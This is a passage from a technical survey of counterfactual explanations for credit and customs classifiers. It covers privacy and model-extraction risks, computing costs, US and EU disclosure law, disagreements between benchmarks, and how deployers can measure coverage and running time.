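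| Contraceptive choice | 4.4% | 3.8% | 93.2% | 16.2 s |
| German credit | 83.7% | 21.4% | 98.5% | 13.3 s |
| Heart disease | 4.6% | 2.8% | 100% | 3.9 s |
| Hospital costs | 6.3% | 3.4% | 91.4% | 17.8 s |
| Informs (income) | 76.2% | 10.0% | 85.3% | 32.2 s |

The alternative is to blur the whole data set first and take counterfactuals from the result. This caused more blurring than CF-K on all six data sets, up to 59.6% on German credit, and pureness fell to as low as 63.8%. CF-K does better because it has to hide only the records it returns.

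Anonymising an explanation can take far longer than finding it. Brughmans and colleagues measured an average of 62 milliseconds for NICE(none) to find one with random forests, though on other data and hardware. Goethals expects a better implementation or a faster computer to reduce the delay. Anonymising also removes detail from explanations, and on five of the six data sets the smallest demographic group lost more detail than the largest, because fewer people share its members' features.

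*Feature-based Learning for Diverse and Privacy-Preserving Counterfactual Explanations* reports worse results from a separate test, in which hiding each record among only two people greatly reduced validity in most cases. The test did not run CF-K, whose code was not public, so the anonymisation it used may have done less to preserve validity. Even when CF-K works well, it leaves private values such as income exact, and an attacker who combines several explanations or already knows something about the people involved may still identify someone.

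In *Multi-Granular Evaluation of Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, Yuan, McAreavey and colleagues recommend artificial counterfactuals instead, because these do not return anyone's record. Artificial counterfactuals can still reveal whether a particular person was in the training data, since the distance from a record to its counterfactual may differ between people in that data and everyone else. Oksuz and colleagues describe a test on home-equity credit data in which an attack using this distance recognised 5.1% of the people in the training data while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. The attack did little better than guessing on some census and diabetes data.

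All these attacks concern the organisation's data or its model. *Private Counterfactual Retrieval* (2024) instead studies ways for an applicant to retrieve a counterfactual without revealing her details to the institution.

### Reconstructing the model

Outsiders can use counterfactuals to copy the model, because a close counterfactual shows where the decision changes. For example, the bank that approves applicants when income plus 80 times age reaches 43,120 tells a 39-year-old that she needs an income of $40,000 and a 49-year-old that he needs $39,200. An outsider who sees both explanations and knows that the rule is linear can work out that each year of age counts as much as $80 of income, and then calculate the threshold of 43,120.

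One explanation is enough to recover the linear model if the bank minimises squared changes. The nearest counterfactual for the applicant on $32,000 then combines a raise of $7,949 with 0.636 years of age. The distance measure counts income in units of $10,000 and age in units of ten years, so these changes are 0.795 and 0.0636. Under this distance, their ratio of 12.5 to 1 is also the ratio of the model's weights. Ten years of age are therefore worth $10,000 / 12.5 = $800 of income, and the counterfactual itself gives the threshold. *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (2026) proves in general that a few well-chosen queries recover a linear model exactly, and that how many are needed depends on the distance measure.

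More complex models take more queries to copy, but not always many. *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations* (2020) describes attacks that train a copy on applications and their counterfactuals. Oksuz and colleagues report that one copy agreed with the original on about 93% of census cases after 1,000 queries, although the attacker knew only each feature's individual distribution. Offering several diverse counterfactuals, as DiCE does, improved the copies.

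Oksuz and colleagues describe an attack by Khouna and colleagues that can copy decision trees and random forests exactly from locally optimal counterfactuals, often with orders of magnitude fewer queries than an earlier attack. A bank cannot prevent copying by explaining only its rejections. *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) shows how a copy's error depends on the number of counterfactuals, even when they all come from one side of the decision boundary.

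Limiting how many explanations each person can request helps against attacks that need thousands, but much less against those that need a handful. Oksuz and colleagues report that adding random noise to counterfactuals, under a formal privacy guarantee, can reduce the accuracy of an attacker's copy of the classifier towards what the attacker would achieve without them. Switching explanations off gives only partial protection, because attackers can compute some kinds of explanation from the predictions.

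Protecting the model can conflict with protecting past customers. When NICE returns $42,000 as an income that would have been enough, it reveals a real customer's income but shows only that the threshold is somewhere below that figure. LIRE returns $40,000, which is no customer's income but is exactly where one of the forest's trees splits. A bank that replaces NICE with LIRE to protect its customers therefore probably makes its model easier to copy.

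## How fast and how complete explanations must be in use

If a bank sends its explanations by letter, it hardly matters whether the algorithm took ten milliseconds or ten seconds. Papers on counterfactual algorithms usually assume a more demanding setting. Schleich and colleagues argue that explanations need interactive speed because they will appear in a user interface, and they call performance the main challenge for deployment in industry. Brughmans and colleagues derive their requirements from customs inspection and consumer credit, and we can roughly estimate what each application demands.

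### How many processors customs would need

Belgian customs handles about 9.5 declarations a second, or roughly 820,000 a day. Little's law gives the average number of explanations in progress as the arrival rate of requests times the time each explanation takes. If each explanation occupies one processor core, this is also the smallest number of cores that can keep up.

The table applies this to average times from Brughmans and colleagues' test on 40 data sets. The shares of flagged declarations are assumptions.

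| Method and classifier | Time per explanation | Cores if all are explained | Cores if 5% are flagged | Cores if 1% are flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NICE(spars), neural network | 14.8 ms | 0.14 | 0.007 | 0.001 |
| NICE(spars), random forest | 573 ms | 5.4 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| NICE(plaus), random forest | 2.09 s | 20 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| DiCE, neural network | 131 s | 1,245 | 62 | 12 |
| DiCE, random forest | 34 min | 19,380 | 969 | 194 |

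The last two columns are closer to what customs needs, because officers inspect only the shipments that the model flags. If it flagged 1% of shipments, officers would get about 6 cases a minute, and at 5% they would get about 29. Both rates fit Brughmans and colleagues' description of officers who check many high-risk cases each minute. If only flagged cases are explained, even DiCE is fast enough with a neural network, but it is hardly fast enough with a forest.

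These figures are minimums, because declarations don't arrive evenly. If 19.9 of 20 cores are busy on average, any burst creates a queue that takes a long time to clear. If arrivals and running times vary as standard queueing models assume, an explanation would wait about 14 seconds on average for a free core. With 25 cores, it would wait less than a tenth of a second. Real declarations may also have more features than the typical test data set. In the same test, NICE's slowest average was 17.4 seconds, on data with 168 features. At that speed, explaining all declarations would require 165 cores, and explaining 1% of them would require fewer than two.

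Adding cores lets the system handle more cases, but it doesn't speed up any single explanation. DiCE would still take more than two minutes to explain a neural network's decision. Customs can start generating the explanation as soon as the model flags a shipment, so the officer waits only if she opens the case before it is ready. If flagged cases usually sit in a queue for ten minutes, she would rarely notice the difference between DiCE and NICE.

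### Credit decisions on a screen

An online loan applicant usually gets a decision quickly, and Brughmans and colleagues consider it bad business practice to make her wait for the reason. Usability researcher Jakob Nielsen's rule of thumb is that a delay of more than about 1 second interrupts a user's train of thought, and one of more than about 10 seconds loses her attention.

DASH, with a median time of 0.061 seconds, easily meets the shorter limit, and so does CF-Maps once it has built its map. The exact solver CPCF had median times of 1.4 to 11.6 seconds, depending on the data set, so it meets only the longer limit, and not on every data set. A median doesn't show how long the slower half of searches take, so a bank that promises an answer within 10 seconds should look at its slowest 1% of searches.

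Speed matters more if the applicant can respond to the explanation. Suppose the bank suggests that she save more, she replies that she can't, and the software searches again with savings fixed. At 43 seconds each, OCEAN's slowest average in the CF-Maps experiment, five such rounds would take more than three and a half minutes, which is longer than most people would wait.

A bank that sends letters needs explanations far less urgently. A hypothetical lender that receives a million applications a year and rejects 40% of them would reject one every 79 seconds on average. At 43 seconds per explanation, it would need about half a core on average. Even at DiCE's 34 minutes, it would need only 26 cores.

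### What US lenders must tell applicants

US law gives lenders much more time to explain a rejection than any of these algorithms needs. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB)'s *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, part of the regulation that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B), gives a lender 30 days from receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. A rejection notice must either give specific reasons or tell the applicant that she can request them within 60 days. If she does, the lender has another 30 days to provide them, so the reasons can arrive as late as 120 days after the completed application.

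One core can produce about 60,000 explanations in 30 days if each takes 43 seconds, but only 75 if each takes nine and a half hours, as with MACE on a small neural network. A few methods are therefore too slow even for explanations sent by post.

On the longer route, the bank may have retrained its model by the time the applicant asks for reasons. Those reasons must describe the factors the bank actually considered, so it has to keep the old model or compute the explanation when it makes the decision. With CF-Maps, it would also have to keep the old map.

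The Fair Credit Reporting Act, which Brughmans and colleagues cite, requires a lender to disclose a credit score it used and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five in some cases. Disclosing those factors does not satisfy Regulation B, according to the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*. Regulation B requires the principal reasons for the lender's own decision, and "failed to achieve a qualifying score" is not an acceptable reason.

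The reasons don't have to be counterfactuals. A notice can simply list "length of residence", without adding that the applicant has lived at her address for too short a time. The comments set no number of reasons but advise that more than four are unlikely to help. They also leave the choice of method open. One method they accept compares the applicant's points for each factor with the average among applicants who scored at or just above the pass mark. Here is an invented scorecard with a pass mark of 85:

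| Factor | Applicant's points | Average near the pass mark | Shortfall | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repayment history | 10 | 34 | 24 | 40 |
| Income | 20 | 30 | 10 | 45 |
| Savings | 5 | 13 | 8 | 25 |
| Time at address | 8 | 10 | 2 | 10 |

The applicant has 43 points. Her largest shortfall is in repayment history, followed by income and savings, so the bank would list those three as its reasons. Suppose the bank also looks for a counterfactual and holds repayment history fixed, because nobody can undo a missed payment. She would have 88 points with the maximum for income and savings, so a counterfactual exists, but it doesn't mention repayment history. The comments forbid a lender to leave out any principal reason, so a bank that sent only this counterfactual would break the rule, even though the counterfactual is valid and meets every constraint.

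Explaining the classifier may also not fully explain the decision. If an application passes the scoring stage and a loan officer then rejects it, the reasons given must come from the officer's review. If the score falls into a grey area and the officer rejects the application, the reasons must come from both stages. When a single factor such as a bankruptcy triggers automatic rejection, the lender must name that factor. An algorithm with 100% coverage of the classifier's predictions could therefore still explain only some of a lender's rejections.

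On 12 May 2025, the CFPB withdrew two circulars on lenders' use of complex models, along with 65 other guidance documents. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022–03* (2022) had stated that lenders must give specific reasons even if their algorithms prevent them from identifying those reasons. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) had added that lenders using AI may not tick reasons on a sample form if those are not the actual reasons. The bureau's Federal Register notice (2025) describes the withdrawal as "not necessarily final" and guidance as generally non-binding. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, explains how lawyers can still use the withdrawn interpretations in court (NCLC, 2025).

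The withdrawal left Regulation B in force. The CFPB has since amended it, with effect from 21 July 2026. *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, by the law firm Cooley, lists three main changes, which concern disparate impact, the discouragement of applicants and special-purpose credit programmes. None concerns rejection notices. Liput (2026), in the trade-press column *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, reports that the bureau issued a "Circular 2026-03" on complex algorithms on 5 May 2026. Liput may have confused it with the withdrawn 2022 circular, which has a very similar number and message. Either way, Regulation B still requires lenders to give specific and accurate reasons.

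### What European law requires

In the European Union, the main duties come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions exist, such as when a contract makes such a decision necessary, but the person can then still ask for human intervention and contest the outcome. Article 15 lets people request meaningful information about the logic involved. Under Article 12, the organisation has one month to respond and can extend this by two months for complex requests.

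The EU's Court of Justice ruled on what this information must include in case C-203/22, on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused someone a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a complex formula or algorithm would not be enough. It added that a national court could accept an account of how far different personal data would have changed the result. Such an account is very close to a counterfactual, but the Court didn't make it compulsory.

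The case also affects access, because a company that wants to withhold information as a trade secret must submit it to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's. In a 2023 ruling on the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court had already held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if lenders rely on it heavily. The vendor of a scoring service may therefore owe the applicant an explanation, and unlike the firm renting the service, it has the model's parameters.

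Article 86 of the EU's AI Act extends to decisions in which a person relies on an AI system's output. If such a decision significantly and adversely affects someone, they can ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right to an explanation covers most systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes credit scoring, but only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

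Under the AI Act, the right to an explanation in Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the chapter on high-risk systems, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring. Article 86 is in a different chapter, and the proposal did not change its date, so on that reading the right already applies in December 2026. However, the rules that classify a system as high-risk are in the chapter to be postponed. A bank could argue that until those rules apply, there are no high-risk systems for the right to cover.

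The revised Consumer Credit Directive also lets a borrower ask for a clear explanation of a credit assessment that involved automated processing. Member states had to apply the directive from 20 November 2026.

| Rule | Who can get an explanation | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation B | Every consumer whom a lender refuses credit, in the notice or on request | 30 days from the completed application, or 30 days from the request |
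| GDPR, Article 15 | People subject to solely automated decisions with significant effects, on request | One month, with a possible extension of two |
| AI Act, Article 86 | People adversely affected by decisions based on a listed high-risk system, on request | None in the article |

None of these rules requires a counterfactual, an answer within seconds, or an explanation of every prediction. Regulation B comes closest to full coverage, but it requires reasons only for rejections and other adverse actions. The European rights depend on a request, but a bank can't know in advance who will make one, so it has to be able to explain any decision they cover.

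Brughmans and colleagues' legal argument for full coverage therefore applies only to a bank that can't list its principal reasons without counterfactuals. Any other bank may lawfully offer counterfactuals only to the 90% of applicants for whom it finds them.

### What organisations are known to use

Bhatt and colleagues interviewed about 50 people from about 30 organisations for *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2020), which is now old but is still the best-known study of explanation in practice. Most of the explanation systems they found served machine-learning engineers debugging their own models, and few served the people the decisions affected. An engineer studying one odd prediction can wait several minutes for an answer and try another method if the first fails.

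Little is publicly known about the use of counterfactuals in live systems. Brughmans's dissertation on NICE at Belgian customs studies implementation rather than daily use, and Tolomei and colleagues' test at Yahoo dates from 2017. DASH, CPCF and CF-Maps date from 2026, and their published tests used benchmark data sets. No lender or public agency seems to have published how many counterfactuals it sends in a year, how long each takes to compute or how often the search fails.

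Several US credit services offer a related tool, the score simulator. The customer picks a change, such as paying off a card, and the software estimates her new score. The software doesn't search for a counterfactual, so it can't fail to find one, but the customer has to guess which changes are worth trying.

User research doesn't settle how fast people need explanations to be either. In *Evaluating the Practicality of Counterfactual Explanations*, Spreitzer, Haned and van der Linden asked people to judge counterfactuals about income and student grades. Participants found the explanations from CARE, a method that balances several goals and respects actionability constraints, more practical than those from the penalty method. The paper defines practicality by five properties, including whether people understand what has to change and whether the change is realistic, but neither running time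 nor coverage is among them. The claim that applications need answers in milliseconds therefore rests mostly on researchers' reasoning about user interfaces.

### What to do when the first method fails

A deployer doesn't have to find one algorithm that meets every requirement. It can combine several, for example in this order:

1. Run a fast method, then check its answer against the real classifier and the constraints.
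2. If the check fails or the method returns nothing, run a slower method with a fixed time limit.
3. If that fails too, give another form of reason, such as the factors that lowered the score most.

If the first method takes t₁ seconds, fails on a share q of requests and passes those to a second method that takes t₂ seconds, the average time is:

t₁ + q · t₂

In Pal and colleagues' test, NICE took a median of 0.023 seconds and failed on 1.1% of queries. If the bank ran an exact solver for a full minute on each failed query, 11 applicants in every 1,000 would wait a minute. The average would still be about 0.023 + 0.011 × 60 = 0.68 seconds, which looks acceptable on a screen. The bank could show the applicants facing the longer wait the other reasons at once and send the counterfactual later.

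How much coverage the second method adds is harder to predict. DASH failed on 0.6% of queries in the same test. If the failures were independent, both methods would fail on about 7 queries in 100,000. But both are more likely to fail for people with tight constraints. At worst, NICE also fails on every query that DASH fails on, and running both gives the same 99.4% coverage as DASH alone. It is therefore better to choose a second method that fails for different reasons from the first. NICE fails when no past record is within the applicant's limits, and an exact solver fails when it runs out of time, so the two complement each other well if the model is small enough for the solver to finish.

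If there are no constraints, the fallback can be the nearest unlike neighbour. That neighbour may differ from the applicant in ten features, though, and the CFPB's comments suggest that nobody benefits from more than four reasons. The deployer should first undo, one at a time, the changes that are not needed to change the decision, as Growing Spheres does. For ten features, this takes at most ten calls to the classifier.

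The bank also needs to record why a search ended without a counterfactual. It can tell the applicant that none exists only if a solver has proved it, not if the search ran out of time. In the US she is entitled to the principal reasons for the rejection in either case, so it makes sense to compute those for every rejected applicant before any search begins. The bank can then add a counterfactual to the notice if it finds one, and a failed search can't delay the notice past the 30-day deadline.

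A customs officer also needs to know why an explanation is missing. The screen could show her that the search ran out of time, along with the model's score and the features that raised it most. She could then start her inspection while a slower method keeps searching.

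## Why published timings and coverage figures disagree

The estimate that Belgian customs would need at least 1,245 processor cores to explain every declaration with DiCE assumes that each explanation takes 131 seconds. That is the average Brughmans and colleagues measured on neural networks. Pal and colleagues also ran DiCE on neural networks but report a median of one millisecond. At that speed, customs would need about a hundredth of one core.

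Two other tests give figures in between. Pawelczyk, Bielawski and colleagues report times for neural networks in *CARLA*, a 2021 software library for comparing counterfactual algorithms, and *Counterfactual Maps* reports times for random forests.

| Test of DiCE | Classifier | Gradients | Time per explanation | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brughmans and colleagues | Neural network | No | 131 s (mean) | 70.1% |
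| Brughmans and colleagues | Random forest | No | 34 min (mean) | 63.3% |
| *Counterfactual Maps* | Random forest | No | 0.9 to 2.0 s (mean) | 83.4% to 99.0% |
| Pawelczyk and colleagues | Neural network | Yes | 0.13 to 0.28 s | 100%, ignoring constraints |
| Pal and colleagues | Neural network | Yes | 0.001 s (median) | 94.5%, including constraints |

### Why DiCE's times differ so much

Part of the gap comes from comparing a mean with a median. In Brughmans and colleagues' test on neural networks, DiCE's mean time was nearly seven times CFproto's, yet DiCE had the better average rank for speed (8.27 against 9.88 out of 10, where lower is faster). So DiCE was probably faster than CFproto on most inputs and extremely slow on some. If 95% of searches took one second and the other 5% took 2,600 seconds, the mean would be 131 seconds and the median one second.

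In the invented example, applying Pal and colleagues' 60-second limit would cut the mean from 131 seconds to about 4. It could also lower coverage by up to five percentage points, because slow searches that would have succeeded would count as failures.

Access to gradients can also affect running time, and Brughmans and colleagues acknowledge that DiCE could run faster with them. But access cannot explain the gap on random forests, where DiCE had no gradients in either test. It averaged 34 minutes in one and at most two seconds in the other, a factor of at least 1,000.

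Differences in the classifier and the data explain some of the disagreement. In Brughmans and colleagues' test, DiCE took 15 times as long on forests as on neural networks, with the same data and type of processor. In CARLA, Wachter and colleagues' penalty method took 0.02 seconds to explain a network trained on the Give Me Some Credit data, but 15.7 seconds for one trained on census data, where it also failed half the time. The type of feature may affect coverage as well. In *Counterfactual Maps*, DiCE failed on 1.0% of queries on the diabetes data, which has only numerical features, and on 16.6% on the credit data, which has none. Fourteen of Brughmans and colleagues' 40 data sets also have no numerical features, which may have lowered DiCE's coverage there.

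Tests use different code for the same algorithm. Pal and colleagues rewrote DiCE in Julia, a compiled language, while CARLA is a Python library. With eight-layer networks, their version took a median of 2.1 milliseconds on the census data and 0.4 milliseconds on the Give Me Some Credit data, compared with 130 and 280 milliseconds in CARLA. The networks and settings also differed, so the code is probably not the only cause.

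An algorithm's settings can determine both its speed and the quality of its counterfactuals. Pal and colleagues' version of DiCE uses the optimiser Adam with a learning rate of 0.05, so its first step moves a feature by about 5% of its range. On the Give Me Some Credit data with eight-layer networks, DiCE's median counterfactual changed one feature by exactly that amount. This suggests that a typical search crossed the decision boundary in one step and stopped.

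Such a search is very fast, but it overshoots when the boundary is close. For one person in that data set, an exact solver found a change 521 times smaller that also worked. Across the whole test, only 8.0% of DiCE's answers were within 5% of the best distance found. A lower learning rate would probably have brought the answers closer but made DiCE slower.

Published timings can also differ because they are for different numbers of counterfactuals. With a single counterfactual, DiCE's similarity matrix has one entry, which is always 1, so the reward for diversity is constant and doesn't affect the search. The time for one counterfactual is therefore a poor guide to the time for a varied set of five or ten.

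DiCE had higher coverage in Pal and colleagues' test, which counted broken constraints as failures, than in Brughmans and colleagues' test, which imposed no constraints. Constraints usually lower coverage, so they cannot explain this difference. CARLA counts broken constraints separately from success. In its tests on networks, DiCE had a 100% success rate, but its counterfactuals broke an average of 0.17 constraints each on the census data and 0.27 on the credit data.

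Hardware is probably one of the smaller causes. Brughmans and colleagues used a 2.9 GHz Intel server processor, and the other two recent tests used newer AMD ones. One of these processors may run a single search several times faster than another, but not a thousand times faster. None of the tests changed one factor at a time, so nobody can say exactly how much each factor contributed.

### Why NICE looks good in one test and poor in another

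NICE's times agree much better. NICE(spars) averaged 14.8 milliseconds on neural networks in Brughmans and colleagues' test, and NICE had a pooled median of 23 milliseconds in Pal and colleagues'. But times in the second test differed widely between data sets. With eight-layer networks, NICE took 7.5 milliseconds on the reoffending data, which has about 4,900 training records, and 0.8 seconds on the Give Me Some Credit data, which has 120,000. A lender with a long customer history should expect a time closer to 0.8 seconds.

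NICE's validity fell from 100% to 98.9%. Constraints can account for the drop, since NICE's guarantee of validity covers only unconstrained explanations. An exact solver proved that four people in the test had no permitted counterfactual. Each person appears once for each of the three distance measures, so 12 of NICE's roughly 100 failures were unavoidable.

The results on distance seem to conflict. NICE(prox) had the best average rank for proximity in Brughmans and colleagues' test, but in Pal and colleagues' test only 14.6% of NICE's answers were valid and within 5% of the best distance. Both measures depend on which other methods are tested. The first test ran every method without gradients, while the second included DASH and several adversarial attacks that use gradients to find the nearest boundary. The same answers from NICE could therefore score well in the first test and badly in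 the second.

The 5% limit is also strict. On 63.6% of queries, NICE's answer was valid and less than twice as far away as the best one. Whether that is close enough depends on the use. An applicant might care whether she needs a raise of $8,000 or $15,000, but a similar gap might not matter to a customs officer who wants to know which features made a shipment suspicious.

### What the broad benchmarks found

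A benchmark that runs every algorithm on the same models and data removes some of these causes. In *A Framework and Benchmarking Study for Counterfactual Generating Methods on Tabular Data*, Mazzine and Martens (2021) compared ten algorithms on 22 public data sets. They trained a neural network with one hidden layer on each data set and used every algorithm, with its default settings, to explain the same predictions, 3,925 in total.

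When Mazzine and Martens compared methods, CADEX, a gradient method adapted from adversarial attacks, had the best coverage, changing the decision for 90% of the inputs. They then counted only realistic counterfactuals, which had numerical values within the data's range, exactly one category for each categorical feature, and consistent related features (for example, a tumour's area had to match its radius). CADEX's coverage fell to about 65%, and no other method exceeded 33%. DiCE returned 48% fewer counterfactuals under this rule, and Growing Spheres returned 77% fewer.

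On data sets that mix numerical and categorical features, DiCE found counterfactuals that changed the decision for 89.6% of inputs. When the counterfactuals also had to be realistic, no method except CADEX succeeded for more than 11.4% of inputs. The rules for realism are much weaker than actionability constraints, since they allow a person to become younger or change birthplace.

Even MACE, whose solver should find a counterfactual whenever one exists, never had coverage above 33%. The cause was probably its implementation or default settings. Mazzine and Martens caution that these factors may have affected their coverage results in general.

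Mazzine and Martens also tested the effect of access fairly directly in their benchmark by running CFproto both with the network's gradients and with estimated ones. On numerical data, the standard deviation of its running time was 2.0 seconds with the network's gradients and 13.1 seconds with estimated ones. When they ran each search twice, CFproto gave the same answer both times for 92% of inputs with the network's gradients and only 18% with estimated ones. On categorical data, the two versions varied about equally in running time, and the version with estimated gradients was more consistent.

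Running time can depend on which decision needs explaining. On one data set, LORE, a method that uses a genetic algorithm, took an average of 66 seconds to get from the common class to the rare one, but 298 seconds in the other direction. A lender that tests an algorithm only on approvals could therefore badly misjudge how long it will take to explain rejections.

CARLA covers 11 methods, three data sets and two kinds of model (neural networks and logistic regression). Riccardo Guidotti's *Counterfactual explanations and how to find them* (2024) later combined a literature review with a benchmark. The most recent broad comparison is by Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues (2026), whose library, *CEL*, has 14 methods and 18 data sets. They object that earlier studies used different data splits, models and measures, and that CARLA does not fix the models, preprocessing and constraints for everyone.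 CEL fixes all three and repeats each test on five different splits of the data.

Most of the methods in CEL that explain individual predictions reached perfect validity on the data sets shown. CADEX, the leader in 2021, was one of the weaker ones, with only moderate validity on mixed data. Like Mazzine and Martens, Furman and colleagues conclude that no method is best on every measure. They define validity as the success rate of the counterfactuals a method generates, so a method could have perfect validity and still find no counterfactual for many people.

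The times in CEL range from under a second for the penalty method to 474 seconds for CFproto, which the library calls CEGP. Furman and colleagues call CFproto impractical at large scale, but they do not say in the main text whether the time is for one explanation or for a whole test set. If the 474 seconds covered 500 people, each explanation would have taken less than a second on average.

CEL's results also can't settle most of the comparisons that matter to a lender. They cover logistic regressions and neural networks, not tree ensembles. CEL includes neither DASH nor any exact solver, and the "NICE" in its library is a density model, not the counterfactual algorithm of the same name.

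### How a method can look better by failing

A benchmark can mislead even if every method runs under identical conditions. In a hypothetical example, 100 rejected applicants ask for an explanation, and 40 of them are hard cases because they are far from approval. Method A answers everyone, taking 0.1 seconds for each of the 60 easy cases and 2 seconds for each hard one. Method B answers each easy case in 0.2 seconds, but searches for 60 seconds on each hard case and returns nothing.

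| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants answered | 100 | 60 |
| Mean distance, easy cases | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Mean distance, hard cases | 5.5 | No answers |
| Mean distance, all answers | 2.86 | 1.5 |
| Mean time, answered requests | 0.86 s | 0.2 s |
| Mean time, all requests | 0.86 s | 24.1 s |

B gives a more distant answer than the other method for every applicant whom both can help, and it uses 28 times as much computing time overall. But if a paper averages only over successful searches, B appears to give answers about half as far away, in less than a quarter of the time.

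Pal and colleagues' results on the reoffending data follow a similar pattern. With eight-layer networks, the attack FAB had a median distance of 0.006 and DASH had 0.144, but FAB's answers were valid for 7% of people and DASH's for 98%. FAB's median was 24 times smaller almost entirely because it covered easier cases. Across all the networks trained on this data, both methods gave a valid answer to the same query 59 times under that distance measure. They tied on 58 of those, and FAB was closer on one.

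In *Counterfactual Maps*, the ratio of Feature Tweaking's distance to the optimal distance on the credit data rounds to 1.0, but the ratio excludes the 63% of queries on which the method failed.

### Scoring that includes the failures

Comparing two methods only on people for whom both find a counterfactual removes the bias in distance, but it doesn't show how often each method fails to find one. Mazzine and Martens, like Brughmans and colleagues, account for these failures by giving a missing counterfactual the worst rank. Under this rule, method A in the invented example ranks first for all 100 applicants.

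Ranks ignore the size of a difference, so a method whose answers are 1% farther away can get the same rank as one whose answers are ten times farther away. They also mix coverage with quality. When Mazzine and Martens counted only realistic answers, CADEX had the best rank for straight-line distance, even though its average distance was 4.54 and the runner-up's was 1.5. CADEX ranked first mainly because it found answers for more people.

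Pal and colleagues keep the size. For each query, they divide a method's distance by the smallest valid distance that any method found, and call the result R. If a method returns nothing or an invalid answer, R is infinite. They then calculate two shares over all queries:

W(α) = share of queries with R ≤ α

J(t, α) = share of queries with R ≤ α and running time ≤ t

W(1.05) is the share of queries with a valid answer within 5% of the best distance. J adds a deadline, so plotting it against t shows what share of people would have a good answer after any given wait. In the invented example with α = 1.5, both methods have a J of 60% at one second. A reaches 100% at two seconds, while B stays at 60% however long the bank waits.

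In the real test at α = 1.05, DASH led every other method from 0.1 seconds onwards under all three distance measures. A system with a deadline shorter than 0.1 seconds might do better with another method.

These curves still depend on the choice of competitors, because a new method that finds closer answers raises R for all the others. They also need an error margin that accounts for the small number of models tested. Pal and colleagues ran 9,000 queries per method, but on only 60 trained networks, and queries on the same network tend to succeed or fail together. When they allowed for this, PGD-bisect's estimated W(1.05) of 41.1% had a 95% interval of 33.5% to 48.6%. DASH's interval was much narrower, from 93.0% to 96.1%.

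### What a deployer should measure

A bank cannot get its own coverage or running time from any of these papers, but it can measure them in a day or two with its own classifier and past applications. The sample should consist of people the bank would actually have to explain decisions to, which usually means rejected applicants, including those the model rejected by mistake. The bank should switch on its real constraints and time limit, then do the following:

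1. Record one outcome for every request: a valid and permitted counterfactual, one that breaks a constraint, one that does not change the decision, no answer within the time limit, or a proof that none exists. Every later percentage should start from the full number of requests.
2. Measure the time of every request, including failures, and report the median, the slowest 1% and the longest. The clock should run from the request to the checked answer, so that it includes any calls to a vendor's server.
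3. Repeat the test with as many requests running at once as the bank expects at its busiest hour.
4. Run the same requests twice and count how often the explanation changes.
5. Compare distances only between people whom both methods answered, and show the number of failures next to the result.

A sample has to be fairly large to reveal rare failures. If 10 of 1,000 requests fail, the true failure rate could plausibly be from 0.5% to 1.8%. The slowest 1% of the same sample is only ten requests, so a reliable figure for slow cases may require several thousand.

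Preprocessing should be measured separately because papers define it differently. Brughmans and colleagues' times for NICE(plaus) leave out the training of its autoencoder, and *Counterfactual Maps* uses the definitions of preprocessing in LIRE's and EECE's own code. A bank should time every step needed to get from a new model to its first explanation, and record how much memory those steps use.

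It can then spread that time over the explanations it expects to produce before the next retraining. With P seconds of preprocessing, n explanations and t seconds for each, the average cost per explanation is:

P/n + t

On the breast cancer forest, with P = 557 and t = 0.045, CF-Maps averages 0.60 seconds per explanation over 1,000 explanations and 0.051 seconds over 100,000.
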